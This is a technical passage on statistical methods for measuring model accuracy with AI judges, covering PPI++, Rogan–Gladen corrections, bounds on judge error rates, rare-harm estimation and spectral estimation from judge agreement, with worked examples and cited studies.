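### Tests on MMLU and MT-Bench

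Dorner and colleagues tested models that are now obsolete, but the theorem does not depend on which models the evaluator uses. On MMLU, they graded one model's answers against another's, then calculated 1/(1 − ρ²) using the real answer key, so their figures assume an unlimited pool and a perfectly chosen weight.

The gain exceeded two only when the best models of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model from Meta. Otherwise it stayed below two, often well below, even when GPT-4 graded the weaker Llama 3 70B. One likely reason is that models share mistakes. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model will pass the wrong answer, whereas the best case above requires the judge to fail every wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, another question-answering test, the gain was below two even when the strongest model graded the weakest.

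In MT-Bench, experts chose the better of two chatbots' answers, and GPT-4 supplied the cheap labels. The gain was close to two for some of the six chatbots, but below two for all of them.

The gain was close to two because judges on MT-Bench agreed with experts 85% of the time. In an even contest, a judge that favours neither side has a correlation of twice its agreement rate minus one. Agreement of 85% therefore gives a correlation of 0.7 and a maximum gain of 1.96, while 95% agreement would give a maximum of 5.3. The theorem does not explain the result, because it rarely applies to contests between close rivals. A chatbot that wins half its contests has a score of 50%, far below the judges' 85% agreement rate.

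In a further test on MMLU, the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, labeled each answer with the probability it gave that answer instead of a plain pass or fail. Probabilities always gave a larger gain. With them, the gain was still below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly weaker. It was slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge.

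Dorner and colleagues extend the limit of two to such judges by replacing the agreement rate with "soft agreement", the average probability that the judge gives to the true label after recalibration. Their condition is that soft agreement is no higher than the model's accuracy p. This extension is weaker than it looks, because the condition holds exactly when the gain from the recalibrated probabilities is at most 2p, which is nearly the conclusion itself. The condition can also hold for a judge that agrees with the expert more often than the model is right. In the running example, the judge's soft agreement is 79.5%, although it agrees with the expert on 88% of outputs.

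### Where larger savings are possible

The most promising exceptions are tasks where checking is much easier than doing. Finding a security flaw in a large program can take weeks, but running code that exploits it takes seconds. A judge that can run the code may make far fewer mistakes than the model that searched for the flaw, and the theorem then doesn't limit the gain to a factor of two. Dorner and colleagues also point to tasks with plenty of data for training a specialised judge.

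Weaker models are another exception, which is useful because many companies use them to save money. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator labels a simple random sample, and choosing which outputs to label can save more labels. But when Dorner and colleagues treated MMLU's 57 subjects separately, the additional gain from a judge seldom exceeded a factor of two within a subject.

An evaluator can also use features of the outputs to decide where to use the predictions. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome is X plus random noise, where X is a visible feature that averages 1, and the prediction is (X − 1)² − 1. As the outcome rises, the prediction tends to rise where X is above 1 and fall where X is below 1. These trends cancel, so the overall correlation is zero and PPI++ gives the predictions no weight. Using them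 only where X is above 1 keeps the estimate unbiased and cuts the variance by up to 16%.

In this example the cut-off happens to equal the average the analyst is trying to estimate. In practice the analyst has to use the labels to learn where the predictions are informative. Xu and Sun offer a method for this and prove that it is more precise than PPI++ in large samples.

### When there are very few labels

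The limits above assume that the evaluator knows the best weight. In practice, the evaluator must estimate it from the covariance between cheap and gold labels in the labelled sample, and 20 labels give a poor estimate of that covariance. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate how much precision is lost by estimating the weight, assuming a pool so large that the judge's pass rate has no sampling error.

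The cheap labels lower the variance in proportion to the squared covariance, and errors in the weight raise it in proportion to the average squared error of the estimated covariance. If both kinds of label follow bell curves, PPI++ beats the gold labels alone exactly when

( Cov(Y, C)² + Var(Y) Var(C) ) / (n − 1) < Cov(Y, C)².

The left side is the average squared error. Dividing both sides by Var(Y) Var(C) and rearranging gives

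|ρ| > 1/√(n − 2).

The correlation has to exceed 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.14 with 50. Weak judges can fall short of that. In Chen and colleagues' Arena comparisons, which used 41 to 49 gold labels, the threshold is 0.15 to 0.16 and the lowest J was 0.14. J is close to the correlation in a nearly even contest, so that judge was about at the threshold.

PPI++ intervals can also be too narrow. PPI++ uses the weight that looks best on the sample, but the usual formula for the interval's width assumes the weight was chosen in advance, so chance correlations make the interval narrower than it should be. With 20 gold labels, normally distributed data and judge scores that are pure noise, the formula gives a variance that is on average 5% below that of the estimate from the gold labels alone, while the true variance is 5% above it.

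Mani and colleagues measured the effect on a set of yes/no labels about proteins. The predicted labels came from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and had a correlation of 0.81 with the gold labels. With 20 gold labels, the 95% intervals missed the true value 13% of the time instead of the expected 5%.

Statistical tests have the same problem. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, simulated comparisons between two equally good systems with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.7. A corrected test should have declared a winner 5% of the time, but did so 10% of the time with normally distributed data and 12% when extreme values were more common. They propose a permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the labelled differences at random and recalculates the result. It kept false positives near 5%, but it assumes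 the differences are symmetric and detects real differences less often.

### Sample splitting

As with a predictor trained on the gold labels, the remedy is to estimate the weight on one half of the labelled sample and apply it to the other, then swap the halves and average the two results. The weight applied to each label is then estimated without that label, so the estimate is exactly unbiased.

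In the running example, Mani and colleagues' formula gives a bias of 0.45/n without splitting, which is 2.2 points with 20 labels and 0.2 points with 200. On the AlphaFold data, splitting also produced wider intervals, which contained the true value more often. When Mani and colleagues added noise to the predictions, the split-sample intervals contained the true value as often as intervals from gold labels alone, while the unsplit intervals still contained it less often.

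The cost is that each weight depends on half as many labels. The threshold for bell-curve data rises to

|ρ| > 1/√(n/2 − 2),

which is 0.35 with 20 labels and 0.21 with 50.

These thresholds can be too low for yes/no labels. On the AlphaFold data, PPI++ should have started to help at 4 labels, or 8 with splitting, but it took about 10 labels, or about 20 with splitting.

Mani and colleagues also give an exact variance for split-sample PPI++ that holds for any kind of label. For the running example with an unlimited pool, it gives these effective sample sizes:

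| Gold labels | PPI++ with sample splitting | Plain PPI | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 20 | 27 | 31 |
| 50 | 64 | 68 | 78 |
| 200 | 296 | 270 | 313 |

With 20 labels, errors in estimating the weight cancel the whole gain. Plain PPI does better because its weight is fixed at 1 and doesn't have to be estimated. An evaluator could also take a weight from an earlier evaluation with the same judge, which would leave the estimate unbiased. But a fixed weight may be far too high. With the weaker judge from the previous section (J = 0.30), plain PPI was much less precise than the gold labels alone.

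Mani and colleagues recommend choosing a plausible range for the judge's quality in advance and comparing the methods across it. In their example, no method was best across the whole range with 20 labels, but PPI++ was with 50. In their experiments, reusing all the labels tended to give smaller errors than splitting them, so splitting is more useful for getting valid intervals than for reducing error.

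### Savings measured on machine translation

Gao and colleagues also measured how much human annotation existing metrics would save. They used six datasets from WMT, an annual machine-translation conference that runs competitions between systems. In each dataset, people had scored translations from 11 to 17 systems, and the same translations also had scores from 25 to 35 automatic metrics.

An evaluator comparing two systems wants to estimate the difference between their average scores. The number of labels saved therefore depends on how strongly the difference in human scores correlates with the difference in metric scores on the same text. Gao and colleagues square this correlation for each pair of systems and average the squares over all pairs. This average is the share of human annotation that the metric saves at the same precision, given a large pool.

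| Dataset | Best metric | Saving with the best metric | Saving with BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX-XL | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX-XXL | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 4.3% |

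BLEU is an old metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. The best metrics are models built specifically to score translations. GEMBA, which uses a general language model to score them, appears in the three later datasets and saved 6% to 9%. All these metrics date from 2024 or earlier, so current judges may save more. Noise in the human scores probably also lowers the figures, as it did in the tests by Chaganty and colleagues.

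Gao and colleagues checked the predicted savings by repeatedly drawing samples and counting how many labels each metric saved in detecting differences between systems. Across metrics, the counted and predicted savings correlated at 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the dataset.

A metric can rank systems well and still save almost no annotation. On the Japanese–English data, the systems' average BLEU scores correlated at 0.94 with their average human scores, but BLEU saved only 1.6% of the annotation. The correction depends on how well the metric predicts human scores for individual texts. BLEU predicts these poorly, which can't be seen from averages over a thousand texts.

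Having both systems translate the same texts saved more annotation than the best metric did on all but the English–Chinese data. When the comparison used only human scores, giving the two systems different texts raised its variance by between 16% and 181% on average, depending on the dataset.

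## Correcting a judge by its measured error rates

PPI++ needs gold labels for each model's outputs, because a judge's average error changes from one model to the next. An older correction uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity instead. If those two rates stay the same across models, an evaluator can measure them once and correct the judge's estimate for every later model without collecting more gold labels.

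### Inverting the link between pass rate and accuracy

The method comes from disease screening. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the adjustment it needs. For a judge, the adjustment starts from the line in the first section:

pass rate = J × true accuracy + (1 − specificity).

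The evaluator knows the pass rate and wants the accuracy. Solving for it gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / J.

In the running example this is (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.55 = 0.80, the true accuracy. The judge would pass 40% of outputs even if the model were always wrong. The actual pass rate is 84%, which is 44 points higher. Each point of accuracy adds 0.55 points to the pass rate, so the 44 points correspond to 80 points of accuracy.

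When J is 0, the formula would divide by zero, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, a tutorial for epidemiologists, points out.

### Why the error rates might carry over

Suppose the evaluator has measured the judge on the model in the running example and now wants the accuracy of a weaker model, which is right half the time. The judge still passes 95% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones, as before, so it passes 67.5% of the new model's outputs. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct accuracy, (0.675 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 50%. The judge's average error is now 17.5 points, but PPI with the old labels would subtract the old average error of 4 points and give 63.5%.

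Lee and colleagues made this argument when they proposed the estimator for AI judges. In their simulation, the true accuracy of the evaluated outputs was 50%, while the accuracy of the labelled outputs varied from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout, but the PPI estimate was biased whenever the two accuracies differed.

Reuse is especially attractive for comparing models. If both scores use the same error rates, the specificity cancels and

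gap in accuracy = gap in pass rates / J.

If two models are each right 80% of the time and each has 10,000 judged outputs, the standard error of this gap is about 0.9 points. With PPI++ and 200 new gold labels for each model, the standard error would be 3.2 points.

### Dividing by J magnifies noise

The evaluator has to estimate the error rates, however. In the labelled sample from the second section, the judge passed 159 of 165 right outputs and failed 18 of 35 wrong ones. That gives a sensitivity of 0.964, a specificity of 0.514 and a J of 0.478, so the corrected accuracy is

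(0.84 + 0.514 − 1) / 0.478 = 74.1%.

With the same labels, PPI gave 78.5% and PPI++ gave 79.9%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how the methods are related. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is the PPI++ formula with a weight of 1/J:

82.5% + (1/0.478) × (84% − 88%) = 74.1%.

To allow for the labelled sample's high pass rate, PPI++ lowers the estimate by 2.6 points, whereas a weight of 1/J lowers it by 8.4 points.

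Fiedler also proves that reuse requires this weight. The difference between two models' pass rates is J times the difference in their accuracy, so any method that estimates accuracy from pass rates has to divide by J. Only labels from the model itself allow a smaller weight.

Putting 1/J into the variance formula for PPI++ gives, for an unlimited pool and a fairly large labelled sample,

Rogan–Gladen variance = ( Var(Y) / n ) × ( 1/ρ² − 1 ),

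where ρ is again the correlation between cheap and gold labels. This is 1/ρ² times the PPI++ variance. In the running example, the Rogan–Gladen standard error is 3.8 points, against 2.3 for PPI++ and 2.8 for the gold labels alone. The correction has made 200 gold labels worth 109.

The estimator therefore beats the gold labels alone only when ρ² is above one half. Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model, so an evaluator who has gold labels for the model's own outputs then has no reason to use Rogan–Gladen. Lee and colleagues derived an equivalent condition and checked seven judges against human votes on Chatbot Arena. None met it, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test of chatbot answers, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it.

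Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a larger variance than even plain PPI unless the judge is perfect. When they simulated a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. In their Arena comparisons with 41 to 49 gold labels, the 90% Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide. These intervals always contained the true win rate, but they were so wide that they gave almost no information about which model wins.

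The same trade-off appears when the evaluator wants to certify that a model's failure rate is below some limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the same line as above to convert this limit into a limit on the share of outputs the judge flags, then tighten it to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. For a model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit, their condition for beating a test that uses only the gold labels also reduces to ρ² above one half. In their experiments, tests based on PPI usually certified safe models more often than theirs did. They accept this because the evaluator can see from their test what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

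A noisy correction can also produce impossible estimates. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, warn that the corrected prevalence is often negative, and that analysts often treat the error rates as exactly known when they are estimates. Negative rates also occur with AI judges. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to language models that recommend films, using a specificity based on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

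### When the judge grades one model better than another

Noise at least shrinks with more labels. Reusing error rates that have changed causes a bias that doesn't.

Suppose a second model is also right 80% of the time, but its wrong answers are more persuasive, so that the judge's specificity falls from 0.60 to 0.40. The judge now passes 88% of its outputs. The correction with the old error rates gives

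(0.88 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.55 = 87%.

The uncorrected judge puts the second model 4 points ahead of an equally good model, and the correction widens that gap to 7 points. A shared correction divides the gap in pass rates by J, so it always widens the gap and never changes which model is ahead, even when the judge has ranked the two in the wrong order.

Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, with Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judging the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each judge saw a question and a model's reasoning with the final answer removed, and decided whether the reasoning was accurate and led to the correct answer. The gold labels came from the answer key. Fiedler set aside a random third of the questions in each subject as the labelled sample and estimated accuracy on the rest.

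The design imitates a common situation. Qwen is the existing model, for which the evaluator already has gold labels, and Gemma 3 is a newcomer without any. The reused correction therefore applies error rates measured on Qwen to both models. For a fair comparison, PPI++ gets the same total number of gold labels, half from each model. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma 3's lead over Qwen were as follows, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

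| Subject | True lead | Uncorrected judge | Reused correction | PPI++ with labels for each model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 (+12.2 to +32.1) | +4.4 (−4.9 to +13.3) |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 (−7.1 to +37.4) | +1.1 (−7.7 to +10.3) |
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

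In biology, the reused correction put the better model 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The judge had passed 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's, and it caught fewer than 40% of either model's wrong answers. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma 3. The correction divided the judge's gap of −12.7 points by Qwen's J, which gives −33. With the second judge, the estimate also put the better model behind, by 21.8 points.

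Some of these judging errors may come from the gold labels. The judge graded the reasoning, but the labels only record whether the final answer was right, so a model that reasons badly but guesses the right answer counts as correct. This is still a weakness of the method, because evaluators often have to use labels that don't quite match the question they gave the judge.

Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model, with twice as many labels, removed the confident wrong answer in biology, but the new estimate of −0.2 points had an interval from −63.5 to +52.8. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overestimated the lead, and even with twice the labels its interval, from 9.0 to 19.5 points, missed the true value. A likely reason is an unlucky split of the questions. With J this low, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the gold labels, so if Gemma 3 did unusually well on the labelled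 questions, the estimate will be too high.

Fiedler recommends checking two things before trusting a corrected comparison: the size of J for each model, and the difference in J between them, ΔJ. In biology, both checks gave a clear warning, and the interval for ΔJ, −0.46 to −0.13, was entirely below zero. In mathematics, neither did. J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, and the interval for ΔJ included zero, but the reused correction still ranked one of two practically equal models above the other.

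ΔJ also has a blind spot. Fiedler derives the bias of a reused correction, for a new model with accuracy p, as

bias = [ p × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − p) × (change in specificity) ] / J,

where J is the old value. A rise in one error rate and a fall in the other can leave J unchanged while both push the estimate in the same direction. If the judge in the running example had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.70 on the second model, J would still be 0.55, but the corrected accuracy would be 62% instead of 80%. Something like this happened in engineering, where Mistral Large's specificity was 0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.80 for Qwen, while its sensitivity differed slightly in the other direction. The interval for ΔJ included zero and the estimated lead was 20 points too high. Comparing the two error rates separately is safer, and Fiedler's checklist asks evaluators to report both.

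These checks require many of the gold labels that reuse was meant to save. In the running example, 200 gold-labeled outputs from the second model would include about 40 wrong ones. With 40 wrong outputs from each model, the standard error of the difference in specificity is 11 percentage points, so the evaluator would detect a fall from 0.60 to 0.40 less than half the time. The same 200 labels would be enough to run PPI++ on the second model without assuming anything about the first.

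The judge's error rates can change with the prompt as well as the model. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and compared how often they made unsupported claims under different prompts. An automatic scorer labelled the answers, and another language model supplied the reference labels. Across six prompts, the scorer wrongly flagged 2.6% to 33.3% of acceptable answers. With only 48 answers per prompt, chance could explain much of that range.

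Crayton then measured the error rates separately for each prompt, which avoids the reuse problem. Crayton used these rates to correct the difference between a prompt that insisted the thing existed and a neutral one. The difference was 11.3 points using the scorer's labels and 7.0 using the reference labels. The corrected estimate was 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, which Crayton judged too uncertain to use.

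### Assuming only bounds on the error rates

If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the Rogan–Gladen standard error in the running example would be 0.7 points instead of 3.8, so nearly all of the noise comes from estimating the two rates. Feng and colleagues found the same in their certification tests, where a test given the true rates beat every practical method, including those based on PPI.

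Nobody knows the rates exactly, but an evaluator may be willing to assume a range for each. Suppose the judge passes 84% of outputs, and the evaluator assumes only that its sensitivity is between 0.90 and 1 and its specificity between 0.50 and 0.70. The formula gives accuracies from 68% (sensitivity 1, specificity 0.50) to 90% (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.70). More judge verdicts will not narrow this range, but narrower assumptions will. With sensitivity between 0.93 and 0.97 and specificity between 0.55 and 0.65, the range is 75% to 84%.

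A wide range can still be enough to answer a question. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, used this approach early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers did not know how accurate the tests were or how tested people differed from everyone else. Stoye assumed that the tests caught between 70% and 95% of infections, that they gave no false positives, and that infected people were at least as likely to get tested as others. These assumptions were enough to show by mid-April that the share of infected people who died in Italy was well above the figure for influenza.

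*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* combines bounds on the judge's error rates with gold labels. It uses maximum likelihood, which chooses the failure rate, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed labels most probable. Chen and colleagues prove that this method has the same large-sample variance as PPI++ when no bounds are imposed. With bounds, it considers only error rates that fall within them.

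The paper analyzes the extreme case where the evaluator fixes the judge's sensitivity and specificity at assumed values. If the values are right, the standard error in the running example is 0.6 points, compared with 2.3 for PPI++. If they are wrong, the estimate has a bias that more data will not remove. For example, if the sensitivity is right but the specificity is off by 10 points, the bias is about 3.4 points. This method beats PPI++ only if the assumed specificity is within about 6 points of the truth, and that margin shrinks as the number of gold labels grows.

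In the paper's experiments, the bounds came from the labelled sample itself, as the ranges that contained each error rate with 75% probability, so they added no outside knowledge. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method lowered the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly the effect of having 10% more gold labels. Dividing the outputs into groups by the judge's confidence, and fitting each group separately, lowered it by up to 30%. The gains were largest with few labels. However, the method uses the same labels both to set the bounds and to fit the model, and the paper acknowledges that its theory doesn't cover this.

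### Rare failures

Correcting for a detector's error rates works worst on rare harms, which are often what a safety evaluator most wants to measure. The detector's sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs it does not flag.

Suppose 0.1% of a model's outputs are harmful, and a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 90% of the harmful outputs, which are 0.09% of the total, and 1% of the harmless ones, which are almost exactly 1% of the total. The overall flag rate is 1.09%, eleven times the true harm rate. With exact error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula recovers the truth:

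(0.0109 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89 = 0.1%.

But now suppose the evaluator estimates the specificity from 200 outputs that an expert has labelled harmless. Its standard error is √(0.99 × 0.01 / 200), or 0.7 points, which is seven times the harm rate. The detector should flag about two of the 200 by mistake. The estimate depends almost entirely on whether it flags exactly two:

| False alarms in 200 harmless outputs | Chance of this result | Estimated harm rate |
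| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 13% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 18% | −0.5% |
| 4 or more | 14% | −1.0% or lower |

An evaluator who rounds negative estimates up to zero would report no harm about a third of the time. In another 40% of cases, the estimate would be more than six times the true value.

The table assumes that the evaluator knows the sensitivity, which is hard to measure because 200 random outputs will usually include no harmful ones. But a mistake in the sensitivity matters much less than one in the specificity. If the true sensitivity were 90% and the evaluator assumed 80%, the estimate would rise from 0.10% to 0.11%. *Boundedly Bad Judges* proves that, for small mistakes in the assumed error rates, the effect of each is proportional to the share of outputs it applies to, which is the harmful ones for sensitivity and the harmless ones for specificity. At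 a harm rate of 0.1%, an error in specificity therefore matters 999 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity.

Adding labels reduces the standard error only slowly. Without a detector, measuring a 0.1% harm rate with a standard error of 0.01% takes about 100,000 gold labels, as calculated in the first section. The Rogan–Gladen correction would need about 1.26 million if the detector's error rates were estimated from a random sample. PPI++ would need about 93,000, only 7% fewer than using no detector, because the detector raises so many false alarms that its flags have a correlation of just 0.27 with real harm. Feng and colleagues warn that their certification test may also be unreliable for rare failures, because it approximates the distributions of the estimated error rates as normal.

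The detector is more useful for choosing what to label. About 8% of the outputs it flags are harmful, compared with 0.1% of all outputs. An expert who starts with the flagged outputs will therefore find harmful ones about 80 times as often as an expert who labels outputs at random.

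## Estimating accuracy from agreement among classifiers

Every method so far needs an expert to grade at least some outputs. If several judges have graded the same outputs, an evaluator can sometimes do without the expert, because agreement between judges is evidence of their accuracy. Two judges that are nearly always right will nearly always agree, and they will agree less often if one starts to guess. Under certain assumptions, the agreement rates determine each judge's accuracy exactly, and those accuracies and the judges' verdicts together determine the accuracy of the model they are grading.

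Most of this literature is about classifiers, meaning anything that sorts items into classes. A classifier can be an AI judge that passes or fails outputs, or a model under evaluation that answers yes/no questions.

### The three-classifier identity

Write the true label Y as +1 for a right output and −1 for a wrong one, and write a classifier's verdict f in the same way. The product fY is +1 when the classifier is correct and −1 when it is mistaken. If the classifier's accuracy is a, the average of this product is

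E[fY] = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1.

When a classifier is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs, its sensitivity and specificity both equal its accuracy a, so 2a − 1 is also its Youden's J.

Now take two classifiers. Y² is always 1, so

E[f₁f₂] = E[(f₁Y)(f₂Y)] = J₁J₂.

The second step assumes that the classifiers are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true label is known, one classifier's verdict gives no further information about the other's. It also assumes that each classifier is equally accurate on both classes. If both were accurate on right outputs but inaccurate on wrong ones, they would tend to be correct on the same outputs, and the average of the product would be larger than J₁J₂.

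The left side needs no gold labels. The product f₁f₂ is +1 when the classifiers agree and −1 when they disagree, so its average is twice the agreement rate minus one. Call this M₁₂. With three classifiers there are three such averages, and

M₁₂ × M₁₃ / M₂₃ = (J₁J₂ × J₁J₃) / (J₂J₃) = J₁².

Suppose the three classifiers have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. The first two agree when both are correct or both are mistaken, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. The other pairs work the same way:

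| Pair | Agreement | M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First and second | 74% | 0.48 |
| First and third | 66% | 0.32 |
| Second and third | 62% | 0.24 |

An evaluator who sees only these agreement rates can calculate J₁ as √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, which means an accuracy of (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 90%. The same calculation gives 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two classifiers, so their accuracies are 80% and 70%.

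With 10,000 outputs and no gold labels, the standard error of the first accuracy would be about 0.8 points. An expert would have to grade about 1,450 outputs to match that.

This precision is useful only if the assumptions hold. Suppose three independent judges each have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, like the judge in the running example. Each agrees with the expert on 88% of outputs, and any two agree with each other on 82.8%. From that pairwise agreement, the identity gives an accuracy of 90.5%, which is 2.5 points too high because the judges are much more accurate on correct outputs than on incorrect ones.

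### Why two classifiers are not enough

Two classifiers give only one agreement rate, and many pairs of accuracies fit it. An agreement of 74% could come from classifiers that are right 90% and 80% of the time, or 98% and 75%, or 100% and 74%.

The same problem arises when sensitivity and specificity can differ. Two pass/fail judges produce four possible patterns of verdicts. The frequencies of these patterns add up to one, so only three of them are independent. The evaluator needs to estimate five quantities: two sensitivities, two specificities and the share of outputs that are correct. Adding a third judge gives eight patterns and seven independent frequencies, which equals the number of quantities the evaluator then needs to estimate.

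Even with three classifiers, agreement rates don't determine which class is which. The identity gives J₁², so J₁ could be 0.8 or −0.8. Classifiers with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with each other as often as classifiers with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%.

The general problem has the same ambiguity. Suppose an evaluator relabels every right output as wrong and every wrong one as right. The judge in the running example then has a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.05, and the model's accuracy is 20% instead of 80%, but every pattern of verdicts is exactly as frequent as before.

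So the evaluator has to make an assumption to determine which class is which. Jaffe and colleagues assume that more than half of the classifiers are better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which fits this kind of model to AI judges, picks the solution that agrees better with the judges' majority vote. A few gold labels would usually be enough to identify the right solution too, since an accuracy of 80% is easy to distinguish from one of 20%.

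### Two populations with different prevalence

In 1980 the biostatisticians Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two medical tests are enough to estimate both tests' error rates without knowing who has the disease, if both are used in two populations with different disease rates. An evaluator could do the same with two judges and the outputs of two models, A and B. The judges' verdicts give three independent proportions for each model, or six in all, which matches the number of unknowns: the judges' two sensitivities and two specificities, and the models' accuracies p_A and p_B.

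Two facts give the solution. A judge's pass rate rises by J points for each point of accuracy, so its pass rates for the two models differ by J × (p_A − p_B). And on the outputs of one model with accuracy p, the covariance of the two judges' verdicts, coded 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, is

Cov(C₁, C₂) = p(1 − p) J₁J₂.

The verdicts vary together only because both depend on whether the output is right. Multiply the two judges' differences in pass rate, divide by the covariance for model A, and the J values cancel:

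(difference for judge 1 × difference for judge 2) / covariance for A = (p_A − p_B)² / ( p_A(1 − p_A) ).

Model B gives a matching equation with p_B(1 − p_B) underneath.

Suppose one judge is right on 90% of both correct and incorrect outputs, and a second judge is right on 80% of each. Model A is right on 80% of its outputs and model B on 50%. The first judge passes 74% of A's outputs and 50% of B's, a difference of 0.24. The second passes 68% and 50%, a difference of 0.18. The covariance between the judges' verdicts is 0.0768 for A and 0.12 for B. Dividing the product of the two differences by each covariance gives ratios of 0.5625 for A and 0.36 for B. The only accuracies that fit both ratios are 80% for A and 50% for B or, with correct and incorrect swapped, 20% and 50%.

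If the two models are equally accurate, the differences are zero and the method cannot produce an estimate. The method also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for both models. This assumption is more doubtful, and it was far from true in some of Fiedler's tests.

### Dropping the equal-accuracy condition

The covariance formula has another advantage, which is that it holds even when a judge's sensitivity and specificity differ. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, used it to rank classifiers. Putting covariances in place of the M values gives

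Cov₁₂ × Cov₁₃ / Cov₂₃ = p(1 − p) J₁².

The factor p(1 − p) is unknown but the same for every classifier, so the evaluator can rank the classifiers by J without any labels.

A larger panel supplies many more pairs than the calculation needs. Each off-diagonal entry in the covariance matrix is the product of two numbers, one for each classifier, so these entries match those of a rank-one matrix. The leading eigenvector of that rank-one matrix contains the classifiers' numbers, up to a common factor, and estimating it uses all the pairs at once. The method is called spectral because it uses this eigenvector.

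Jaffe and colleagues added the missing step of estimating p. When AI judges grade a model, p is the share of the model's outputs that are correct, which is the accuracy the evaluator wants to measure.

They look at three classifiers at a time. For each output, take each judge's verdict minus its average verdict and multiply the three deviations together. If the judges are conditionally independent, the average of this product, T, is

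T = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) J₁J₂J₃.

T is negative when most outputs are right, because the product is then dominated by the few outputs that all three judges fail. When the J values are positive, dividing T by the square root of the three covariances multiplied together removes them:

T / √(Cov₁₂ × Cov₁₃ × Cov₂₃) = (1 − 2p) / √( p(1 − p) ).

Only p is left. To see it work, add two more judges to the running example, with errors independent of the first judge's and of each other's:

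| | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First judge | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 84% |
| Second judge | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 76% |
| Third judge | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 77% |

From the verdicts alone, the evaluator calculates covariances of 0.0616 (first and second), 0.0352 (first and third) and 0.0448 (second and third), and a T of −0.0148. The ratio is −1.5, which corresponds to p = 0.80, the model's true accuracy.

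For the first judge, p(1 − p)J² is 0.0616 × 0.0352 / 0.0448 = 0.0484, so J is √(0.0484 / 0.16) = 0.55. Its pass rate of 84% then gives a specificity of 0.60 and a sensitivity of 0.95.

With 10,000 outputs, the standard error of the model's estimated accuracy would be about 1.1 points, roughly what 1,300 gold labels would give. PPI++ with one judge and 200 gold labels had a standard error of 2.3 points. If the three judges err independently, their verdicts alone give a more precise estimate than the expert's 200 labels.

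Jaffe and colleagues prove that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of outputs, as it would with gold labels. Their second method computes the error rates for each possible value of p and keeps the value that makes the observed verdicts most probable. It was more accurate than the first in their simulations, but it requires the whole panel to be conditionally independent, whereas the first requires this only of every set of three classifiers.

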